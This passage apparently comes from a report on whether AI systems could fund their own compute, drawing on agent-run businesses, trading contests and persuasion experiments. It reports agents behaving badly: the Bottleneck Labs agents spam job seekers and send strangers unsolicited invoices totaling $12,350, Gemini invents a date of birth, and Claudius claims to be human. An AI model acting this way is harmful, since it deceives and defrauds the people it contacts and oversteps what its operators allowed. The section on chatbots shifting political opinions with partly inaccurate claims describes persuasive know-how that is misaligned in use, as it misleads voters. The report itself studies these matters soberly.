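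GPU rental prices are good evidence that a typical holder could not earn this much. If anyone could rent a GPU for $2.74 an hour and reliably sell that hour's output for $240, buyers would bid up the rent until most of the gap closed. Rents rose in 2026, but by far less than that. Model owners' fees and competition among sellers account for part of the gap, and the tests also leave out several costs.

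The tests don't measure whether a system can find clients, because in every test someone has already chosen the task and given it to the model. A system with 60 digital workers and enough clients for three has 57 idle workers, however cheaply they could have done the job. If the terms of its compute grant allow it to lease out its chips, it would sensibly charge at least as much for its work as the chips would earn in rent. If the terms forbid leasing, even a job that pays 10 cents an hour is better than nothing, so systems with such grants could undercut sellers who pay for their compute.

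A system that cannot make an enforceable contract also has a problem getting paid. A client could accept the work and refuse to pay, and the usual remedy, demanding money in advance, requires the client to trust the seller. Human freelancers can solve this by building a reputation over many jobs, but a system whose model changes every few months may have to convince clients after each change that its old reviews still apply.

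Low trust in the seller also makes the work worth less, because the client has to check it more. In the GDPval example, GPT-5's attempt is worth buying only if checking it costs less than $140, so a client who would spend $150 on checking should turn it down even if it were free.

The human effort of setting up a task has a similar effect. The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks supplied the instructions and files, and Epoch AI's staff had to gather the material for their own tests. At GDPval's average pay of about $54 an hour, a client who spent an hour longer preparing a task for GPT-5 than explaining it to a colleague would use up the $54 that the attempt was worth.

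## Live trials in which AI systems run businesses or pay their own costs

An AI system that had to fund itself would need to find customers, get them to pay and keep its costs below its income, which the systems in the controlled tests did not have to do. Since 2025, several companies have tested whether AI agents can do this by giving them real money and a business to run. In most cases the experimenters paid for the inference, so the agents in effect had guaranteed compute for a few days or months. Most of the businesses lost money even before counting the cost of compute.

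### The break-even condition

An agent supports itself when its expected income covers what it costs to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write this as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs are inference (inf), outside tools and software services (tool), rented servers and storage (cloud), transaction fees (tx), and failed attempts (retry).

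Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops and takes in $60 a day. It spends $30 on inference, another $9 on inference for failed attempts, $10 on tools, $5 on servers and $1 on fees. That comes to $55, so it keeps $5. A compute guarantee would pay for the inference and servers, and the agent would keep $49. But if it had so few customers that it took in only $10 a day, it would lose $1 a day even with the guarantee.

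The condition suits agents that sell digital work. A shop also has to pay for goods, wages, rent and advertising, and a compute guarantee covers none of these. The agents in these trials also got a lot of free help from people.

Some developers build agents, such as Conway Research's Automaton (February 2026), specifically to earn their own upkeep. Qu and colleagues suggest that such an agent keep its money in a cryptocurrency wallet, since anyone with the key can use one without proving who they are. Some inference sellers and new cloud services already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could in principle pay its main bills this way.

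Documented earnings are small. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also say that one model, MiniMax M2.5, can cost as little as a dollar an hour to run. At that price, the blogging agent would have spent $168 to run nonstop for the week, and might have just broken even if its tools and fees cost no more than about $32. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues saw only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long, and noted that no comprehensive benchmark measures revenue and running costs together.

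### Project Vend

The best-known trial began as a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a mini-fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Claudius at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

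Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on the second phase, describes a shop that ran much better. Claudius now used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It had a system for tracking customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was making it follow procedures. In the first phase it had tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, but now it had to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business added a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London.

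Giving Claudius a manager was less successful. The manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of free items, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. In one message, it set a revenue target of $15,000, reported $2,649.20 so far and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A grant holder that used surplus compute to run a copy of itself as a supervisor could have the same problem. Adding an agent with a separate job, designing custom merchandise, worked better.

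Anthropic doesn't report the shop's total profit or its inference costs, so it's unclear whether the shop ever met the break-even condition. The shop had some advantages, since its customers worked in the same offices as the machines, and people stocked the shelves, delivered orders and approved purchases. But some of those customers spent months trying to trick it. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, until an employee told them about the law. Claudius also tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

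Anthropic suspects many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them run their businesses like a friend trying to be nice. Outsiders also exploited this helpfulness. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire inventory, which bankrupted it.

### Andon Labs' simulated and real shops

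AI models do much better at this in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It has to negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and deal with late deliveries and refund demands. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ended the simulated year with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The record had been rising by about $822 a month.

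These profits look large enough to pay for the compute. A run takes 60 million to 100 million output tokens, which would cost $900 to $1,500 at $15 per million, or $2,400 to $4,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. Input tokens would add to that, possibly a lot, because the agent has to reread its earlier work, but a profit of $15,000 would leave at least $11,000 to pay for them.

The simulation supplies customers, which makes selling much easier than in a real shop. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and the day of the week, so a machine with sensible stock and prices will sell, while a real shop with both can still have no customers.

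Andon Labs also runs a real shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and instructions to open a store. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who visited about five months later, in September 2026. Luna had $60,000 left of its initial $100,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens. At that rate the money would run out in seven or eight months, less than halfway through the lease. The reporter visited in the afternoon and found nobody else in the shop, which stocked items such as wooden board games, random paperbacks and fancy soap dispensers. Buying a can of soda required ordering it from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name, Olipop, as "lollipops" and said the shop didn't sell them.

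Luna's clerks do the physical work and sometimes overrule the AI. One said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. Their legal employer is Andon Labs, according to *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

In Stockholm, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café with a budget of $21,000. Mona handled much of the setup well, arranging electricity and internet service, advertising for staff, getting permits for outdoor seating and opening accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at running the café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in sales in less than a month and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish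 on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the amount of text the model can consider at once.

The café didn't recover from its high early spending, which Andon Labs had hoped was due to setup costs. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that most days brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Early sales had averaged around $200 a day, so business seems to have fallen as the novelty wore off. Free compute would remove the token bill, but ten purchases of $10 each would bring in only $100, which probably wouldn't pay one barista for the day, let alone the rent.

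### Eight businesses with no revenue

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, had agents sell things online, where they don't need staff or premises. Its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial with a simple existing iPhone app that had 61 users. The agent got a Mac, $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It finished with 66 users, no new revenue and $250.50 left.

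The agent made some good changes to the app's code, then reasonably concluded that the business needed customers more than engineering, but it had great trouble reaching any. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta. The founder of a patients' forum gave it permission to advertise there, but a bot check blocked it, so it asked him to post the message himself, and he agreed.

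Eventually the agent arranged to pay 50 people a total of $99.50 through a testing service and encouraged them to buy the app, so it was paying for its own sales. The agent also had trouble spending money. The bank's system failed to supply the security code for a virtual card. The agent's session with a second card provider expired, and it then logged back in with the wrong email address. In the last 12 hours it changed the app's price six times and finally made the app free. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The agent's balance fell by $99.50, so most of the rest was presumably spent on inference.

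The follow-up, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each had a Mac, a bank account, a payment service and an email address. Together they earned nothing, spent about $360 and used about $2,800 of inference, or roughly $5.60 per agent per hour. Their paid ads appeared 76 times, and their sites attracted 11 genuine visitors.

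Some of the agents tried to make up for this by email. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite people's résumés and collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts on the forum Hacker News. One recipient complained there of getting about three messages a day. Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of software code and sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then turned to the payment company Stripe, which emails customers when a business invoices them, and sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok sent similar invoices totaling $81. Bottleneck Labs halted both agents and voided the invoices.

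The agents didn't do this to pay for their compute, since Bottleneck Labs was paying for it. They did it because they had been told to make money and had run out of better ideas. A compute guarantee might therefore not prevent such behavior in a system that was still trying to make more money.

Nearly all the agents spent most of the three days asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. They had free inference but often failed to come up with a use for it. The conversion argument depends on holders finding something useful to do with their surplus compute.

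The only payment any of the seven received was $5 that Grok paid itself, which Bottleneck Labs left out of the revenue. Multiplying the number of calls to a service by its list price could greatly overstate how much AI agents sell to one another, because it would count free trials, failed calls and an agent's payments to itself.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* from December 2026, used stronger models than earlier trials and gave them better access to business tools. The models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a payment service, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited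 sales messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The product also had to be something customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money, but a few made sales. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, for $698. Most of that came from energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316) and printed funeral programs ($338). It spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini made one sale, for $128, and lost an average of $256. Astra sold nothing but won the contest because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business. It spent little on ads and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An older version of Astra had the best score in Andon Labs' simulation.

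Fable may be close to breaking even on everything except compute. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its ads into purchases, while Faisal puts the usual rate for businesses run by people at about 4%. At that rate, the same number of clicks would have brought in about $1,640, against spending of about $1,710. This assumes the extra orders would have cost nothing to fill, which is roughly true of a report but less so of a printed program. Andon Labs also thinks the models are getting close to running a profitable business.

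The reported losses exclude compute. At the Bottleneck Labs trial's cost per agent-hour, compute would have added about $6,400, more than twice the total reported loss. This estimate is rough because the models and workloads differed.

| Trial | Revenue | Costs other than compute | Loss with free compute | Cost of compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, 24 hours (Bottleneck Labs) | $0 | $99.50 | $99.50 | probably about $350 |
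| Seven agents, 72 hours (Bottleneck Labs) | $0 | $360 | $360 | about $2,800 |
| Fifteen businesses, 77 hours (Andon Labs) | $826 | $3,568 | $2,742 | not published |

Free compute would have removed nearly 90% of the loss in the seven-agent trial, but it wouldn't have made any of these trials profitable. A holder of guaranteed compute could have done better by leasing out its chips. At the October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, one H100 would have brought in $211 in 77 hours, while the best of Andon Labs' 15 businesses lost $18. So if a grant allows leasing, that is currently a better choice for the holder than starting a business of this kind. If the grant forbids leasing, the holder would probably do better working for clients who already know what they want, as in the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index.

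### A simulated economy with a daily charge

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) tested agents that did not have to find customers. They built small simulated worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. The agents spent units of energy, which stood in for compute credit. Each agent started with 38 units and spent 3 a day on upkeep plus 0.08 on each call to its model. Agents that ran out were eliminated. Each world offered three cybersecurity puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and an automatic checker awarded the units for correct solutions.

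Even so, the agents earned only about a quarter of what they used. In the 12 main worlds, they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, while their upkeep and model calls used about 3,800. They relied mainly on their starting balances, and the average agent lasted about 11 of the 25 days. Each day's puzzles were worth 70 units and six agents used about 29 units a day, so the puzzles could have supported all of them if they had solved enough.

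The agents sometimes helped each other by transferring energy. They made 86 transfers in these worlds, 34 of them to agents that didn't have enough energy for the next day's charge. In 30 of those 34 cases, the recipient survived the charge. In a separate world without puzzles, where no agent could earn anything, the agents made no transfers.

In four further worlds, the closest to a compute guarantee, balances were still visible but no longer affected who survived. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1. But the agents still competed for control of access to the puzzles, making 36 promises of access, trading votes for access five times and holding 89 contested elections. This suggests that agents with assured upkeep might still compete for influence, but the evidence is weak. The worlds were few and small, and energy had become useless in them, whereas a real holder of guaranteed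 compute could still use extra compute. Zhang and Shang also set how scarce energy and work would be, so their results don't show how much a real market would pay.

### Failures of skill and failures of access

Some of the trials failed because the agent made poor decisions, as with Mona's gloves and Claudius's discounts. Others failed because the agent lacked the access to carry out a sensible decision, as with the missing card code and the bot check on the patients' forum. A compute guarantee helps a little with poor decisions but hardly at all with lack of access.

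More compute can let an AI system think longer and check its decisions, and it might let Mona keep more of its past orders in context. But some of these mistakes have cheaper fixes. Claudius improved partly because it could see what it had paid for its stock and had to look up prices before quoting them. A list of past orders might have kept Mona from buying so many gloves. Better models also help, as they did in the second phase of Project Vend.

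Access problems involve identity, payment and reputation. Many websites require users to identify themselves when they sign up, which agents can't easily do. Gemini twice made up a date of birth, while Fable refused to enter a false one. Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. Someone with legal standing can solve much of this by opening accounts for the agent, as Andon Labs did. The agents with those accounts made 12 sales, while Bottleneck Labs' agents made none, though this may be partly because Andon Labs used better models. Bottleneck Labs' agents also had bank accounts, so payment wasn't their only obstacle.

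A guarantee could help most by giving an agent time to build a reputation. Few new businesses run by people would look good after three days. An agent with no compute bill to pay could keep a website open for a year, serve a few customers well and collect their reviews. It would still have to pay for advertising and materials until the business grew, and the café in Stockholm shows that staying open doesn't always bring customers.

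An agent can also spend its time on work that damages its reputation. Bottleneck Labs' agents sent 2,797 emails in three days and made no sales. Mail providers blocked one of the agents, and job seekers warned each other about a different one. Websites put up bot checks partly because of this kind of behavior, so the spam could also make access harder for other agents. With more free compute, the same agents could have sent much more spam.

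## Trading and forecasting contests

An AI system that trades would avoid most of the problems the shopkeeping agents had. It wouldn't need to find customers or win their trust, because an exchange matches buyers with sellers who never meet. A sale pays out almost at once, and a bet on tomorrow's weather pays out within days. If guaranteed compute can earn money without much help from people, trading seems the most likely way.

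Economic theory suggests the returns should be small. Traders as a group earn the market's return, so one can beat the average only if others fall short of it, and fees reduce everyone's return. In the stock market, the average return is usually positive, but an agent can earn it without any thinking by holding an index fund. In a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, the average gain is zero before fees.

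Copies of a trading model compete for the same profit unless they look at different markets. Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 55%, and sellers offer 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each that pay $1 if it rains. Whoever buys them all can expect to make $50. A hundred copies of the model would find the same bargain and still have only $50 to share. If they bid against each other, they would push the price toward 55 cents and their profit toward zero. Translation doesn't have this problem, because a hundred copies of a translator can serve a hundred clients. Trading copies can compete even if they have different owners, since anyone who can rent the model can use it to find the same bargain.

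### Contests with real money

The research firm Nof1 ran the first season of its Alpha Arena contest from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model got $10,000 to trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, with only numerical data and no human help. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

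| Model | Final balance | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss slightly higher, at more than 62%. The six models started with a combined $60,000 and ended with about $42,300. A contestant that had kept its $10,000 in cash would have come third.

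Seventeen days is too short to separate skill from luck. DeepSeek was once more than $13,000 ahead, according to ForkLog, but finished with a profit of $489. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes a later contest in which ten models traded foreign currencies. After six weeks, Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the best returns, GPT and GLM were near break-even, and DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. Qwen did well in both contests, but a model ranked at random would finish in the top three of ten 30% of the time.

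In *Prediction Arena*, the most detailed record, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days from January to March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its positions. It could then search the web, keep notes and trade, with at most 15% of its account in any one market. Each of the six lost between 16% and 31% of its starting money.

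One of them, an early version of Grok 4.20, predicted weather and financial markets correctly for 17 days in a row and was up 15.5% on February 6. Five days later it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets settled against it at the same time, and it finished the contest down 20%. If the contest had ended on February 6, the result would have seemed to show that an AI could beat the market.

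Trading costs explain part of the losses. On these markets, the price at which an agent can buy is often 2 to 5 cents above the price at which it can sell. An agent that buys at 50 cents and sells at 48 loses 4% even if prices haven't moved. The models sold at least half of their positions before the event was decided, and fewer than a third of those early sales made a profit. Nobody took the other side of some orders. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed old Kalshi data and found a similar pattern. Naive trading did badly because of fees and losing bets, while a simple rule that took fees into account stayed competitive in volatile periods. The rule is to bet that a price far from its recent average will return to it, which takes almost no compute.

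The same six models lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, another prediction market, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi by Zhang and colleagues' count. They could search the whole exchange on Polymarket, but on Kalshi they had to choose from 29 series of questions, and most of the bets they held to the end there were about weather. They may have chosen better markets on Polymarket or found better prices, but the data can't separate these explanations. The models also traded less on Polymarket. The model with the worst result on Kalshi had the best result on Polymarket, a return of exactly 0%, because it made no trades there.

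### How backtests overstate profits

Many studies of trading agents report profits. Most rely on backtests, which replay past prices and add up what the agent would have earned. This is risky with a language model because its training data may cover what happened next. An agent tested on whether to buy a stock in January 2022, for example, may have been trained on reports of how the stock did that spring. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) points out that this information is in the model's weights, where cleaning up the input data can't remove it, and so looks for a remedy in how the model produces its answers.

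The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) collects evidence on how much this matters. In one study, models could recall exact index levels and returns from before the end of their training, but none from after it. Telling a model to ignore what it knew about later events did not help. Another study found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios, which measure return above a safe investment per unit of risk, were 51% to 62% lower after the end of training than before it. With a drop that size, an agent that appeared to beat a safe investment by 10 percentage points would beat it by only about 4 to 5 points at the same risk.

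*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tested the explanation more directly by estimating how likely a Llama model was to remember each event. For events before the model's training ended in December 2023, its forecasts were more predictive when it was more likely to remember the event. This link disappeared in 2024 data. A related error is to test only on companies that still exist, which leaves out those that went bankrupt. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests using a framework called FINSABER, in which much of the excess return of language-model traders vanished once both errors were corrected.

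Leaked knowledge doesn't always help, though. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes "blindfolded" tests, which hide asset names and dates. In one study it covers, hiding company names in headlines improved returns, apparently because the model's general impressions of a company had been distracting it.

Tests on prices from after a model's training are more trustworthy, and some are mildly encouraging. In *StockBench* (2025), buying the stocks and holding them for four months returned 0.4%. Most agents did better, and several earned more than 2%, which on $100,000 is over $1,600 more than holding. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found that agents often beat buying and holding, but the results depended heavily on the underlying model. One agent's return on Tesla stock ranged from −39% with GPT-4.1 to +22% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

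None of these tests is long enough to establish a small edge. Even *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which ran 21 models for 50 trading days, covered only a fifth of a trading year. Suppose an agent beats the market by 5% a year on average, and its results relative to the market typically vary by 20% a year. Over 50 days, its expected lead would be 1%, but luck would typically move that lead by about 9% either way. It would take 64 years for the expected lead to reach twice the typical effect of luck.

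### Forecasting as well as people

Forecasting contests have no trading fees or prices and rank entrants only on how well they predict. AI systems have improved quickly at this. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places a month earlier.

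Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

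In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had likely tied on ForecastBench, another benchmark, with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predictions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, partly because the human forecasts all date from July 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair.

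However, a trader needs to be more accurate than the price, so being as accurate as an expert may not be enough. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for half of its questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would score by copying that price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, about what they would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it would have scored 70.9, so their adjustments to the price made the forecasts worse.

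Dominus also ran statistical tests comparing 527 forecasters with the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat it. The AI system Cassi and the typical superforecaster came closest. The comparison puts forecasters at a disadvantage because it uses a market price ten days newer than the one they saw.

Forecasts of company earnings show the same gap between accuracy and profit. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a system from the startup Samaya came closer to actual earnings than Wall Street's estimates in 40 of 50 cases. If the cases were independent coin flips, this would happen less than once in 80,000 tries. But share prices reflect what traders expect, and traders may already allow for small errors in analysts' published estimates, so Samaya's forecasts can make money only if they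 are better than the traders' own.

### Bots that report large profits

The largest reported profit appears in Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026). The founder of the forecasting startup Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, which is about 16 doublings, or one every two weeks. Another startup, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both claims but says the stock market result could be luck. Both come from founders describing their own products, and founders whose bots lost everything have less reason to report their results.

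The Kalshi story is plausible partly because the founder didn't expect to repeat it. Another seven months at that rate would have produced more than $100 billion. He told Alexander that there was only so much easy money on Kalshi, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for the rest. As the argument about copies predicts, the profit went to whoever arrived early and shrank as others brought the same skill.

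Zhang and colleagues' models lost money on the same exchange, but they had only a basic search tool and a short list of markets. Startups add software that guides a model through long research and can look for pricing errors in hundreds of markets a week. Alexander says that a person who finds a mispriced market can often invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, so a bot gets much of its advantage from being able to keep finding new ones.

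Contest prizes are a safer but small source of income. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) offers bot makers a total of $175,000 a year, and the fall 2026 Metaculus Cup has a prize pool of $5,000 (Metaculus, 2026). Even the whole $5,000 would buy only about 1,800 GPU-hours at the October price.

### The capital needed to cover running costs

An agent can support itself by trading only if it has at least *C*/*e* in capital, where *C* is its yearly running cost and *e* is its edge. The edge is the yearly return, after fees, above what the agent would get by holding the same assets.

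At the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues give for a cheap model, an agent that runs all year costs $8,760. With a 5% edge, it needs about $175,000:

| What trading has to pay for | Cost per year | Capital at a 5% edge | Capital at a 1% edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A cheap model at $1 an hour | $8,760 | $175,000 | $876,000 |
| One H100 at $2.74 an hour | $24,000 | $480,000 | $2.4 million |
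| As much as leasing out the seven surplus GPUs | $168,000 | $3.4 million | $16.8 million |

With only $10,000, the size of an account in these contests, the same edge earns $500 a year. A compute guarantee would turn a yearly loss of $8,260 into that $500 gain. This meets the break-even condition, but it is a tiny return on the compute. If the grant allowed leasing, the holder could earn as much by renting out one GPU for less than eight days.

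Free compute could be more useful in markets that are too small for anyone else to research. FutureSearch charged Alexander $8 for one forecast. Suppose a contract costs 52 cents, its true chance of paying out is 55%, and sellers offer only $100 worth. Buying them all brings an expected profit of about $5.80, so a trader who has to pay $8 for the forecast would expect to lose money. A system that makes the forecast with compute it cannot lease out would still expect to profit. It would have to find about 29,000 such trades a year to earn as much as the surplus GPUs would bring in rent.

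### Why information is the main limit

More thinking did not reliably produce better trades. Zhang and colleagues found no link between how many tokens a model used and its returns. Claude Opus 4.5, which used the most tokens, lost more than the most efficient model. In *StockBench*, models trained to reason at length did not consistently beat those that weren't. Both studies compared different models, so a given model might still trade better with more compute. Adding more forecasters didn't help either. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, far more than the ten best bots did.

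Compute helps most when an agent already has an edge and can use it in many markets. In the rain contract example, the true chance was 55% and the price was 50 cents. An agent with that edge would need about 400 independent bets for its expected profit to be twice the typical swing from luck. A bot that bets on hundreds of markets a week could reach that ratio in a few weeks, while a stock trader with a small edge might need decades. If the bot had no edge, its results would also show that sooner.

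More capital only multiplies an agent's gains or losses. With twice the money, Zhang and colleagues' models would probably have lost about twice as much. An agent that can beat a large market, such as US stocks, is limited by its capital. Trammell and Patel expect bigger investors to earn higher returns, but small investors may have the advantage on prediction markets, where buying a few thousand dollars' worth of an underpriced contract can be enough to remove the discount.

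Most of these agents had no information that other traders lacked. Within each contest, the models generally worked from the same data, and anyone could rent most of the models. According to Metaculus, winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources and other bots about 1.0, which suggests that adding a different source helps more than spending another hour thinking about the same one. A holder of surplus compute could sell some of it to buy data, but so could its competitors. To keep an edge, it would need something they couldn't easily buy, such as a better private model or facts it had gathered itself.

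## Persuasion experiments and the step from resources to influence

An AI system with guaranteed compute may seek people's cooperation as well as their money. It can try to persuade people directly by using compute for conversations, or it can first earn money and spend it on advertising, donations, lobbying or hired people. Researchers have tested direct persuasion in randomized experiments with tens of thousands of participants. Current models are very persuasive once a conversation has started. The conversation costs a few cents, and most of the expense comes from getting people to take part.

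### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In the largest experiments, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Each person rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that had instructions to change their view, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the average setup moved opinions by 9.4 points. (This doesn't mean that it won over 9.4% of people, since many people may each have moved a little.)

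Talking with GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear gain from interaction, so the advantage may depend on how the model conducts the conversation.

The experiments also measured what different improvements add:

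| Change | Added effect, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalizing the arguments | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how a trained model responds. That difference affected persuasiveness more than a hundredfold increase in training compute would, according to the fitted trend.

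A compute guarantee is mostly used for inference, so the closest test of surplus compute is having a model write several replies and choosing one to send. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 replies, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. With open models, writing 12 replies instead of one added 2.3 points, or about 0.65 points per doubling. In the last experiment, which used only commercial models, writing 20 replies added 0.8 points, or less than 0.2 per doubling. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models' replies are too similar for the choice to matter much. Instructing a model to use facts takes almost no extra compute and adds about as much as the extra replies did for open models.

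A holder with only a few chips could still be persuasive. Choosing among replies raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger 2024 version of GPT-4o. Buying personal data about the audience wouldn't help much, since no method of personalization added more than one point.

### More claims, less accuracy

Facts were persuasive largely because of their quantity. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one. With every improvement combined, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, with about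 30% of claims inaccurate.

The false claims seem to be a side effect. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." So a holder that cared about its reputation might not lose much influence by giving up some inaccurate claims, if it could replace them with accurate ones.

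### Voters, petitions and donations

*Nature* published related experiments in the same month, December 2025. Before the 2024 election, 2,306 US citizens talked with a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the shift remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The effect was larger on people who opposed that candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025).

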